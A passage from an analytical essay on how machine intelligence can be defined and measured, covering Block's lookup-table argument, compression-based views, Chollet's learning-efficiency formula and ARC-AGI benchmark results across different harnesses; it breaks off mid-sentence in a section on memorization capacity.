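Block knew that nobody was going to build his machine. He guessed that there are about 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation needs about 100 of them, which gives 10^1,500 conversations. The universe has far fewer particles than that. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, made a more detailed estimate. He limited each of the judge's messages to 500 characters, consisting almost entirely of the 10,000 commonest English words, and still got about 10^367 possible messages. For roughly fifty exchanges, he put the tree at about 10^17,500 branching points. (Exactly fifty would give 10^18,350, but neither tree would fit in the universe.)

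Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, asked instead how long a conversation the largest possible table could cover. He imagined storing one bit in every cube of space 10^−35 metres across, below which he thought that storing information would create a black hole, and rounded the total for the observable universe up to 10^200 bits. English carries about five bits of information per word, which means that guessing the next word is about as hard as choosing among 2^5 = 32 equally likely words. Every extra bit of conversation doubles the number of cases that the table has to cover, so the limit is

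log₂(10^200) ≈ 664 bits

Shieber rounds this to 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if he had underestimated the universe's capacity by a factor of 10^1,000, the table would cover only about 800 words.

Signals also take time to travel, so a larger table takes longer to deliver its replies. Shieber later calculated in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) that a table the size of the universe would last about 37 seconds if signals were instantaneous. Allowing for travel time brings the limit down to about 27 seconds, however large the universe is. A table with a radius of one mile and a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

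These limits apply to complete tables. A much smaller table would be enough if its builders knew which questions the judge would ask, which is the problem of contamination again. Shieber's solution is for the judge to pick *k* conversations at random from all the possible ones. If the machine could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it would reply sensibly in more than three quarters of the sample would be below *e*^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. Benchmark designers rarely sample this way, so these figures don't apply to ordinary test scores.

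### Does it matter that the machine is impossible?

Block replies that his argument needs only a logically possible machine, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, which a single conceivable counterexample would refute. He also speculates that if matter were infinitely divisible, the table might fit inside something the size of a head. Shieber points out that under the laws of physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides. This undermines Block's speculation but not his main reply, which Shieber accepts.

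Shieber proposes to count a system as intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything, with the added condition that it doesn't need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. No physical machine could have that much storage, so any machine that passes enough long and varied tests almost certainly meets the condition.

Block had already considered a similar amendment, which he credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He thought it conceded his point by making intelligence depend on what happens inside the system. He also called it ad hoc. Shieber disagrees, since the condition is just a precise way of requiring that the machine has not memorized its replies.

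I don't think physical impossibility defeats Block's conclusion, but it does limit how the conclusion can be used. It is logically possible for falling lumps of ice to leave a line of footprints in fresh snow, so walking does not consist of leaving footprints. Anyone who finds such a line should still conclude that somebody walked there. Similarly, a long and unpredictable conversation can be excellent evidence that a machine isn't using a complete table, even though intelligence doesn't consist of conversation. Shieber claims no more than this, and he leaves open whether some other argument against the test might succeed.

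### Who did the thinking

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, disputes step 4 instead, by considering where the table came from. If an actor plays Aunt Bertha live over a text link, nobody credits the link with intelligence. Now suppose that a crowd of actors records a reply to every message the judge might send next, and the machine plays back the right one. The actors could work two messages ahead, then three, and eventually record the whole hour in advance. McDermott finds no point in this series at which the judge stops talking to the actors, so he would disqualify any table that people had written, just as he would disqualify a hidden actor.

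A table could also come from a program. Suppose cognitive scientists write an intelligent program that models a person's thinking. Compilers, which translate programs into instructions a computer can run, sometimes make programs faster by writing out repeated steps in full, so an instruction to do something three times may become three copies of the step. Since the conversation lasts only an hour, a compiler with unlimited space could continue until only a list of cases was left, one for everything the judge might type. That list is equivalent to Block's table. Each change is mechanical and leaves the replies unchanged, so McDermott asks at what point the program stops being intelligent. He sees no plausible answer and concludes that we cannot rule out that the table is intelligent.

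McDermott's argument is not fully convincing, because many small changes can add up to a large one, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. It is also hard to reconcile with his treatment of the actors. To replace the program's reasoning with a ready-made reply, the compiler has to determine the program's output at that point, which seems to amount to running it. The program would then have done its thinking before the test began, as the actors did, and the table would only relay the results.

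Block suggested that programmers might shrink his table with some of ELIZA's tricks. In McDermott's example, the judge says his name is Pradeep and later asks the machine what his name is. A complete table needs a separate branch for every possible name, but a program can store the name and use one branch that prints it. This removes a vast number of entries because the branches were identical except for the name. McDermott argues that a program with enough tricks to fit in a real computer would no longer be a table, and that finding those tricks is what AI researchers do.

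### Multiplying with and without a table

Multiplication is a smaller-scale example of how much such tricks can save. A table of the products of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999 has 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million entries. The largest product, 99,980,001, lies between 2^26 and 2^27, so each entry needs 27 bits. The whole table takes 2.7 billion bits, or about 340 megabytes.

Someone who noticed that the order of the numbers doesn't affect their product, so that 37 × 52 equals 52 × 37, could delete nearly half the table. Noticing how products depend on the digits would let them delete almost all the entries. The method children learn at school needs only the products of single digits, which fit in under 90 bytes, and instructions for shifting, carrying and adding. A program for it takes a few hundred bytes, about a millionth the size of the table.

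The table and the procedure give identical answers for four-digit numbers. The table may be faster, because the procedure must multiply up to sixteen pairs of digits and add the results. But the procedure can compute 12,345 × 6 in the same way as any other product, while the table has no entry for it. Extending the table to five-digit numbers would take 10 billion entries of 34 bits each, or 42.5 gigabytes. The procedure would need more working space but no extra instructions.

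An engineer who had only the table and had to fit it into a kilobyte would have to discover something very close to multiplication. Ordinary file-compression software would not come close to that size, because it mostly looks for repeated strings. Compression and use are connected because storing a lot of information in a small space requires finding regularities, which often apply to cases outside the original data.

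Storing every answer in a table is much less feasible for language. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000^100 = 10^400 possible 100-word passages. Most are gibberish, but at five bits per word, about 2^500, or 3 × 10^150, are plausible English. The universe is thought to contain only about 10^80 atoms. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and measurements suggest that a model can memorize only a few bits of text per parameter. If it answers sensibly about passages that were not in its training data, it must be using something they share with passages that were.

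The regularities a system learns might still be shallow. A system that had learned only spelling, stock phrases and the usual layout of a business letter would still compress text better than one that treated every string of letters as equally likely.

### The shortest description

Mathematicians have an exact definition of how far anyone could compress something. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, which appeared in Legg and Hutter's formula as a way to weight environments, is

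*K*(*x*) = the smallest length(*p*) for which *U*(*p*) = *x*

Here *U* is a fixed reference computer, *p* is a program for it, and *U*(*p*) is what the program prints before it stops. Choosing another reference computer changes *K* by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that makes one computer simulate the other.

A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a short program can print it. So do the first million digits of pi, although they look random and ordinary compression software would find almost no patterns in them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. There are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings, so fewer than one such string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

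Researchers can prove that a description is not the shortest by finding a shorter one, but they usually cannot prove that a description is the shortest, because no program can calculate *K* in every case.

The definition also ignores how long the program takes to run, though a compact description is useful only if it gives answers in time. The rules of chess determine the best moves, so a program of a few kilobytes could play perfectly by searching each game to the end. But it would be useless in a match because the search would not finish in the lifetime of the universe.

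### Why predicting is compressing

Language models compress text by predicting it. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same model. The sender takes the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. She keeps the slice for the actual token, divides that slice among the possible second tokens in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. She then sends a number in the final slice. The receiver divides the interval in the same way, sees which slices contain the number, and recovers the text exactly.

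If the model gave the first two tokens probabilities of 1/4 and 1/8, their slice is 1/32 wide, and it takes about five bits to specify a number inside it. A better prediction leaves a wider slice, which takes fewer bits to specify. For a text of *n* tokens, the length of the message is within about two bits of

−log₂ *p*₁ − log₂ *p*₂ − … − log₂ *p*ₙ

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Apart from the base of the logarithm, this is the penalty that developers reduce when they train a model. A predictor that gave equal probability to all 10,000 words would need about 1,330 bits for a 100-word passage. One that needed five bits per word would use 500.

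The receiver needs the model to decode the message, so a fair measure of compression must include the model's size. Otherwise, a program that contained the whole text would appear to compress it to nothing.

### Compression as a test of intelligence

Marcus Hutter, who devised the universal measure of intelligence with Legg, started a prize for compression in 2006. Contestants originally had to compress 100 million bytes of English Wikipedia. Since 2020 they have had to compress a billion bytes, and the prize fund is 500,000 euros. Entries must reproduce the text exactly, and the size of the decompression program counts towards the total. In September 2024 Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll reduced the total to about 110.8 million bytes, or 11 per cent of the original. The common compression program gzip reaches about 32 per cent. The rules limit memory and running time and forbid graphics processors,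 so large language models cannot compete.

Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested such a model in 2023. Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, compressed the same billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.3 per cent of their size. It was trained mostly on text, but it also compressed small images to 43.4 per cent, against 58.5 per cent for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent, against 30.3 per cent for the audio format FLAC. The image and speech results suggest that the model can find patterns in kinds of data it was not mainly trained on.

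The Wikipedia result is less impressive because Wikipedia was part of Chinchilla's training data. These percentages also exclude the size of the model. Its parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so the compressed text and the parameters together are about 140 times the size of the original. A far smaller network, with 3.2 million parameters, compressed the text to about 18 per cent of its original size, including the parameters. A large model makes more sense when people use it to compress much more than a gigabyte of data, since they store it only once.

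In 2024 Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared compression with benchmark scores in about thirty publicly available language models. The comparison covered general knowledge, programming and mathematics, and used recent text that the models were less likely to have memorized. In each field, models that needed fewer bits per character to compress the text had higher average scores, and the relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of about −0.95.

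This is good evidence that compression predicts ability among models of that kind. It does not show that ability consists of compression, because more parameters and more training data improve both. Huang's group also tested models before they were further trained to follow instructions, and reinforcement learning can change the relationship. It greatly raised R1-Zero's score on competition mathematics but was not designed to improve the model's prediction of ordinary text, so most of the gain would probably not have shown up in a test of compression.

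To predict a passage from a mathematics book, a model has to guess the author's choice of words, the names in the examples and the punctuation. Working out the answer to a problem may help with only one or two tokens in a hundred. Every correct guess improves compression, but the guesses that need reasoning may contribute very little to the total improvement.

In 2025 Ori Yoran and colleagues tried a test closer to Kolmogorov's definition. They gave language models sequences of data and asked for the shortest program that would print each one. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, two leading models from 2024, did poorly, although they predict text very well. The task requires a model to identify a regularity and state it as a procedure, which it doesn't have to do when it only assigns probabilities. Models that reason at length may do better.

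### What a short description leaves out

Chollet, whose measure rewards efficient learning, accepts that compression and intelligence are related but says they are not the same. The shortest account of the past contains only what past situations required. The future is uncertain, so an intelligent system should also keep information that has not been useful yet.

If a cook's guests have never had allergies, the shortest notes that would let her repeat her past successes can leave out which sauces contain nuts, because that never affected whether a meal went well. When a guest with a nut allergy arrives, she would be better off with longer notes that include this information.

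Chollet's objection applies most to compression that keeps only what past tasks required. It applies less to Hutter's contest, where entrants must reproduce every character and so cannot discard a detail because nobody has needed it. A language model falls in between. Developers train it to predict the details of its text, but its parameters cannot hold all of them, so training favours whatever most improves prediction. Chen Shani and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models' categories were more compact than people's, by a statistical measure, while people's categories preserved finer distinctions. Those distinctions may waste space, or they may be useful in situations the measure does not cover.

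### Doing more with less

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, treat compact understanding as central to intelligence but doubt that a wide range of abilities is evidence of intelligence. They reserve the word "intelligence" for solving problems quickly and with few resources, using concepts that are easy to modify and reuse. Their example is the inverse-square law, under which an effect falls to a quarter of its strength when the distance doubles. The same law applies to gravity, electric charge and sound.

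A calculator has many efficient procedures, but Krakauer and colleagues don't call it intelligent, because it cannot draw analogies between them or turn one into a new ability. A gifted mathematician may be much worse at arithmetic, yet she can explain more and more with a modest set of ideas. By this standard, the few hundred bytes that replace the multiplication table are not intelligent either. The procedure works on numbers of any length, but it can only multiply, and the credit for intelligence belongs to whoever discovered it.

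This is a problem for measuring intelligence by the size of a finished product. A student can copy a short procedure as easily as a long table, so the procedure's shortness doesn't show whether she could have found it herself.

Krakauer and colleagues suspect that language models are closer to a large collection of calculators than to a mathematician. Developers have given them enormous numbers of parameters and trained them towards one benchmark after another. Outsiders usually don't know what the training data contain, so they often cannot rule out that the benchmark questions were included.

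Krakauer and colleagues therefore want evidence from inside the models. One possible example is a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. This representation is a compact summary, since many sequences of moves lead to the same position. But another study found that it amounted to a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues saw only weak evidence that the network used the representation to predict legal moves.

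Higher benchmark scores since 2025 do not answer this objection, because it concerns how the models get their results. But it is hard to say how compact a system has to be. A 140-gigabyte model is far larger than a physics textbook and far smaller than a table of 10^150 passages. The mathematician's "modest set of ideas" also depends on a brain with roughly a hundred trillion connections. Her understanding looks compact only when described as ideas, and researchers have so far described only parts of language models that way.

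Krakauer and colleagues also stress how quickly people can acquire an idea. In one line of research, monkeys and people learned by trial and error to associate arbitrary symbols, with different pairings in different contexts. Both developed a pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, that let them infer which context they were in. People could form this pattern within minutes when someone explained the task in words. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown instruction to have the same effect in a language model. Models do follow new rules given in their context window, but this does not show that they have reorganized their knowledge around those rules.

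## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Krakauer and colleagues treat how fast people pick up an idea as one of several signs of intelligence. Chollet made that speed the definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, where he treats skill as a product of intelligence, not a measure of it.

Suppose an engineer works out the answer to an IQ test question and writes a program that prints it. The program answers that question correctly but can't solve any others. Chollet says the only intelligence here is the engineer's.

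A trained program is not necessarily more intelligent than a hand-written one. Chollet imagines a table of situations from a video game, with a good action for each. In a new situation, the program takes the action listed for the most similar one. With enough examples, it could play any video game superbly, but it would still fail in situations unlike those in the table. He thought the neural networks of 2019 were much like this. OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of the public getting to play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

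### The learner and what it learns

Chollet's formal definition keeps a learner apart from what it has learned. It uses these terms:

- A *task* presents situations, scores the responses to them and gives feedback. Chess is a task, and a position on the board is a situation.
- A *skill program* takes in a situation and produces a response. It is a frozen copy of what a system can do at one task at one moment.
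- An *intelligent system* produces skill programs and revises itself in response to feedback.
- A *curriculum* is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through in training.
- *Priors* are the relevant information that the system holds before training starts.
- *Experience* is the relevant new information that it receives during training.

At each step of training, the system produces a skill program, the program responds to a situation, and the system uses the feedback to revise itself. The last skill program then handles new situations without the system's help, and its average result is its skill. A pupil, however, can keep learning during a school exam, so Chollet would count the exam as more training, without feedback.

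If a company trains a neural network to play a game, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. People usually ask instead whether the finished network is intelligent.

### The share that training does not supply

Chollet measures these terms with Kolmogorov complexity, written *H*. He also uses a relative version, *H*(*a* | *b*), the length of the shortest program that produces *a* when given *b* as input.

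Call the shortest program that does well enough in the evaluation the solution. Call the shortest program that does perfectly in training the training solution. The generalization difficulty of the task is then

*GD* = *H*(solution | training solution) / *H*(solution)

The difficulty is the share of the solution that the training did not supply. Chollet describes it as the share that the training solution explains, but his formula gives the remainder. If the solution takes 1,000 bits, and producing it from the training solution takes another 300 bits, the difficulty is 0.3. It is zero if the training solution already does well enough.

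In a small example from Chollet, a system has to label points on a line as true or false. In training it learns that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The very short rule that positive numbers are true fits both points. The system then has to label −0.1, which is also true, so the short rule fails. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds, because −0.1 is 0.25 away from the true point and 0.65 away from the false one. This example is the basis for Chollet's remark that the shortest account of the past can leave a system unprepared.

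A developer might have built the missing part into the system in advance. Chollet therefore prefers a "developer-aware" version of the difficulty, in which the initial system is free as well:

*GD* = *H*(solution | training solution, initial system) / *H*(solution)

He measures priors and experience in the same units, as shares of the solution:

*P* = [*H*(solution) − *H*(solution | initial system)] / *H*(solution)

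*E* = Σ [*H*(solution | current system) − *H*(solution | current system, new data)] / *H*(solution), summed over the steps of training

Only information relevant to the task counts as experience. Having stored every railway timetable in Europe barely lowers a system's measured efficiency in learning chess. Repetition counts only for a learner who still needs it. If two pupils hear a rule explained ten times, and one understands it the first time and the other only the tenth, one explanation counts as experience for the first pupil and all ten count for the second.

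### Two learners with equal skill

Chollet's full formula for the intelligence of a system is

*I* = Avg { *ω* × *θ* × Σ [ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ] }

The average covers all tasks in a chosen scope, and the sum covers every curriculum *C* that brings the system up to the required skill.

- *θ* is the required level of skill at the task.
- *ω* is the value that the evaluator places on reaching it.
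- *p*(*C*) is the probability of that curriculum. A system that reaches the required skill only half the time gets credit only for that half.
- *GD* is the developer-aware generalization difficulty.
- *P* and *E* are the system's priors and experience.

A second version of the formula replaces the required skill with the highest skill that the system can reach.

Suppose Mira and Tom are learning an unfamiliar card game. The shortest good strategy takes 1,000 bits to write down. Both already have 200 of those bits from other card games, so *P* is 0.2 for each. One round of practice contains the other 800 bits. Mira learns them all in one round, so her experience is 800/1,000 = 0.8.

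Tom absorbs only 200 bits per round. The first round offers him 800 bits that he doesn't have, the second 600, the third 400 and the fourth 200. That adds up to 2,000 bits, so his experience is 2. After the fourth round he plays exactly as well as Mira, and a test of skill would not tell them apart. If the generalization difficulty is 0.3 for both, and *ω*, *θ* and *p*(*C*) are all 1, their scores are

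Mira: 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.3

Tom: 0.3 / (0.2 + 2) ≈ 0.14

A computer program whose developer has built in the whole strategy would play as well as either of them but score 0. Its priors are 1, it needs no experience, and its generalization difficulty is zero because the initial system already contains the solution.

This nearly reverses the storage account, because relevant knowledge that a system starts with counts against it, by raising *P* and often also by lowering *GD*. Chollet still holds that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions about it, and that inborn assumptions make people efficient learners. He counts assumptions about how to learn, such as the expectation that nearby events are connected, as part of intelligence, and would subtract only knowledge about the world. He admits that the line between the two is unclear. For example, the brain's machinery for navigating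 a flat surface could be classed as either, and a score would depend on which the evaluator chose.

### Objections to the definition

In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and generate more examples of it, and treats learning efficiency as a separate dimension. Ng counts a language model with fixed parameters and fully predictable output as intelligent in a field if it keeps answering questions in that field correctly, even though it can no longer learn. Ordinary usage gives this some support. A retired judge who can't form new memories may still analyse a familiar kind of case better than most lawyers, and few people would say she has no intelligence.

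Chollet could reply that the fixed model is a skill program, and that the intelligence lay in the process that produced it. This reply works well for a chess program but is less convincing for a model that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game from information in its context window, since such a model is still learning in a sense, although its parameters stay the same. Chollet's own definition allows a skill program to have a working memory and to adapt within its task, so the boundary between learner and product is not very firm. But Ng's definition also has a drawback, because it lets a system that relies on memorization or exhaustive lists count as intelligent, presumably including Block's table of conversations. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful for research, not that it is the one true definition.

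Another problem is that no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexities in the formula in every case. Changing the reference computer also affects the formula more than it affects a single complexity, because a constant that hardly matters to one large number can greatly change a ratio, as the logician Yuri Gurevich points out in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024). Suppose a task has a generalization difficulty of 1/100 on one computer. On another computer, where both complexities are a million bits larger, the difficulty is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost exactly 1, so the same task goes from nearly the easiest possible to nearly the hardest.

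Gurevich accepts that researchers could in principle agree on one computer with as little built into it as possible, but they still couldn't calculate the formula's result, or even approximate it to within a fixed error. He concludes that the mathematics is best read as inspiration and that Chollet's approach doesn't really rest on it. This seems right, since the tests that grew out of the definition are scored on solved puzzles and moves rather than bits. But it does mean nobody can use the formula to settle a close comparison between two real systems. Gurevich also doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though he accepts that efficient learning is one way intelligence shows itself.

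Chollet openly favours tasks that suit people. He builds his tests on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that people are born with basic expectations about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and simple geometry. The tests would put a system without these expectations at a disadvantage, and would give no credit for a natural grasp of four-dimensional space, which people lack.

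Chollet argues that human intelligence is specialized, much as an athlete can climb, swim and play basketball but cannot survive on Venus. People can find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple program that always goes to the farthest unvisited point. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents. He says that evaluators have to choose a scope, and that the human scope is the only one they can properly assess at present. This is a fair defence as long as people describe the result as a measure of human-like intelligence, but it gives no reason to think that a low scorer lacks every kind of intelligence.

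### Three generations of puzzles

Along with the definition, Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second. In one puzzle, a red shape and a blue shape lie apart, and the red shape moves towards the blue one until they touch. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second from scratch, choosing its size as well. Every cell must be right, and the test-taker has three attempts.

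Chollet wanted to exclude acquired knowledge and practice. The puzzles use no language, and he ruled out even arrows, because people have to learn what arrows mean. Every puzzle is different, and he kept 200 of the 1,000 private so that developers could not prepare for them. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, credits this set with showing when AI systems moved beyond pure memorization, in late 2024.

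A computer could solve many of those puzzles by brute force, trying vast numbers of combinations of simple grid operations until one fitted the examples. ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, was meant to prevent this too, with puzzles that combine several rules or change a rule according to context. In one public puzzle, a key shows shapes in different colours, each with a different number of holes, and the test-taker has to give every other shape the colour of the key shape with the same number of holes. The colour for each number of holes changes from grid to grid, so nobody can learn it beforehand. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-2*, ordinary people can solve the puzzles without special training.

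In both sets, the test-taker gets all the relevant information at the start. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, uses games instead. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of hand-designed, turn-based games with no instructions and no stated rules or goals. One, labelled tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do, how the guards behave and what counts as winning.

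The scoring also discourages endless trial and error because it depends on how many actions a player takes. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions taken by those who completed each level. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) uses action efficiency as a measure of learning efficiency, and predicted that it would allow the first formal comparison between people and AI systems.

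### How the scores rose

Language models did very badly on the second set at first. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'* (2025) reported at the launch that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.3 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 scored 0. OpenAI's o3 reached 3.0 per cent in May 2025. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5 per cent.

Part of the explanation is that systems began checking their own work. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best entries in the 2025 competition proposed a solution, tested it against feedback, revised it and repeated the process. This suits the puzzles well because a proposed rule can be checked exactly against the example grids. Repeated revision also takes computation. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 per cent at $2.20 per puzzle, while the company Poetiq scored 54 per cent at $30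 per puzzle by using Gemini 3 Pro with repeated revision.

The games lowered scores again, but only briefly. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent. These scores are not percentages of games completed. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent.

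OpenAI launched a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), published on a Brazilian technology site the next day, reports that it was the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The size of the improvement depends on the harness around the model. With one harness, the September model had already scored 99.9 per cent.

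### Two scores on the same day

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September model's results on the same unpublished games in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features OpenAI designed for its model. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record of a game when it gets too long, instead of cutting it off. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons.

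| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model scored far higher with OpenAI's memory features and no extended reasoning than with maximum reasoning and only its own notes. There should be little private reasoning to preserve when reasoning is off, so much of that gain presumably comes from a better record of the game. At maximum effort, the run also cost less with the adapter ($17,332) than without it ($26,098).

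OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part as well. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, without training the model further, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

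Comparing results across harnesses can therefore badly exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that after Astra's launch many people compared its 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, and acknowledged that TNW's own coverage had done the same. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7 per cent, still a very large improvement.

It is less clear which harness better measures intelligence. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it treats all companies' models alike and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Deciding what to write down is also an ability, and Astra was good at it. It kept compact notes in its own shorthand, recording, for example, the player's position and direction and whether it was carrying anything. And testers cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves,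 so they know less about what produced the score.

Under Chollet's definition, though, general-purpose memory seems to be part of the system. He explicitly includes memory in his definition, and his intelligent system has an internal state that it revises after each piece of feedback. A harness that discards the thinking behind every move discards part of that state. If a person playing a game forgot everything after each move except a page of notes, a low score might mean that she learned slowly or that her notes were poor. The people who set the human baseline played with their ordinary memories, so the adapter comes closer to their conditions.

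Other additions would not qualify so easily. A maze solver that OpenAI's engineers had written for these games would add to the system's priors and so lower its score under the formula. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run code, and it wrote its own maze solver for tu93 and then other programs to handle combat and patrols. Nobody had supplied the solution, but the human players could not run code. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

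If the right memory can bring a weaker model up to a stronger one's level, the ARC-AGI-3 games may no longer separate good learners from very good ones. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a claim of this sort for Claude Opus 5 running in the company's own harness. The claim needs independent confirmation because the company is reporting on its own product.

### What a high score shows about learning

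Chollet's formula rewards a system for needing little experience, and Astra's results are impressive on this point. At maximum effort in the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level. A program that tries moves until something works would not be this efficient. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has worked out how a game operates, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected efficiency in actions to keep distinguishing people from AI systems.

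The results provide much less information about priors. Chollet wrote that AI systems with more built-in knowledge than his tests assume should not take them, and language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about mazes, guards and video games. Many adults have played such games too, so the comparison is less lopsided than it sounds, but nobody has measured how much of the solution the people or the models already knew before the test.

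A lot also depends on when learning is assumed to start. If the system is the finished model, its experience of tu93 is a short series of moves. If it is the untrained network together with the training procedure, its experience includes everything relevant in trillions of tokens, and it looks like a very inefficient learner. A person's learning could likewise be counted from the beginning of the game or from birth. Chollet's formula works with either starting point, but an evaluator has to use the same one for the model and the person. An evaluator could compare a finished model with an adult to see which learns a new game faster now, or an untrained network with a newborn to see which needs less experience to reach that ability. People would probably win the second comparison easily.

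The main formula leaves out computation, although Chollet suggests that evaluators could add it. ARC Prize spent $26,098 on the Standard run at maximum effort. It paid people $12.78 per game before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for about 2,000 human attempts. Most of that fee pays for a person's time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy the brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

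ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which are not guaranteed when someone moves to a new country and has to find work, make friends and deal with the tax office. Near-perfect scores are therefore good evidence of efficient learning, but only within a small, well-defined part of the range of skills humans can learn.

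Practice may also account for some of the improvement. Chollet wanted a test that nobody could prepare for, and ARC Prize keeps its test games unpublished. But anyone can play 25 public ones, and a developer could produce thousands more in the same style. Training on them might teach a model good general ways to explore an unfamiliar game. Or the model might mainly learn what the designers of these particular games tend to do, which Chollet would call "bought" skill. The score would be the same in either case.

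Practice can't explain all gains in score, since OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games without training it. The same model also beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended, though the sequel presumably shares much with the first game. Scores from a benchmark's release day are probably the most informative by Chollet's definition of intelligence, because developers haven't been able to prepare for the format. For ARC-AGI-3 that score was 0.50 per cent, but poor memory may have lowered it. A cleaner test would be to publish an entirely new kind of puzzle and run existing models on it the same day, with their usual memory switched on.

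## Recall and reasoning in language models

When a language model answers a question correctly, it may have recalled the answer from its training text, recalled a method and applied it, or found a method of its own. Since most developers don't publish their training text, researchers have looked for indirect ways to estimate how much of what models do is recall.

### How much a model can memorize

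A model that correctly gives the value of 2^100 may have memorized the 31-digit number or calculated it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use this example to argue that a model can reproduce part of its training text without having memorized it. They distinguish unintended memorization, which is information a model holds about particular training examples, such as the wording of one web page, from generalization, which is information about the process that produced the examples, such as the rules of arithmetic.

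One way to measure memorization is by compression. Suppose a passage takes 300 bits to encode using a reference model that has learned the general patterns of the language, but only 120 bits using both the reference model and the model under study. The model under study then holds 180 bits of information specific to that passage.

To find the most that a model can memorize, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random tokens, which have no general pattern to learn. They drew each token from 2,048 equally likely ones, so it carried 11 bits, and a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704 bits. For *N* sequences,

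memorized bits = 704 × *N* − *L*

where *L* is the number of bits needed to encode all the sequences using the trained model's predictions. If the model has learned nothing, *L* is 704 × *N* and the result is zero. If it predicts every token with near certainty, *L* is close to zero and it has memorized everything.

The models memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25.1 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. Across models of different sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with one billion parameters, this gives

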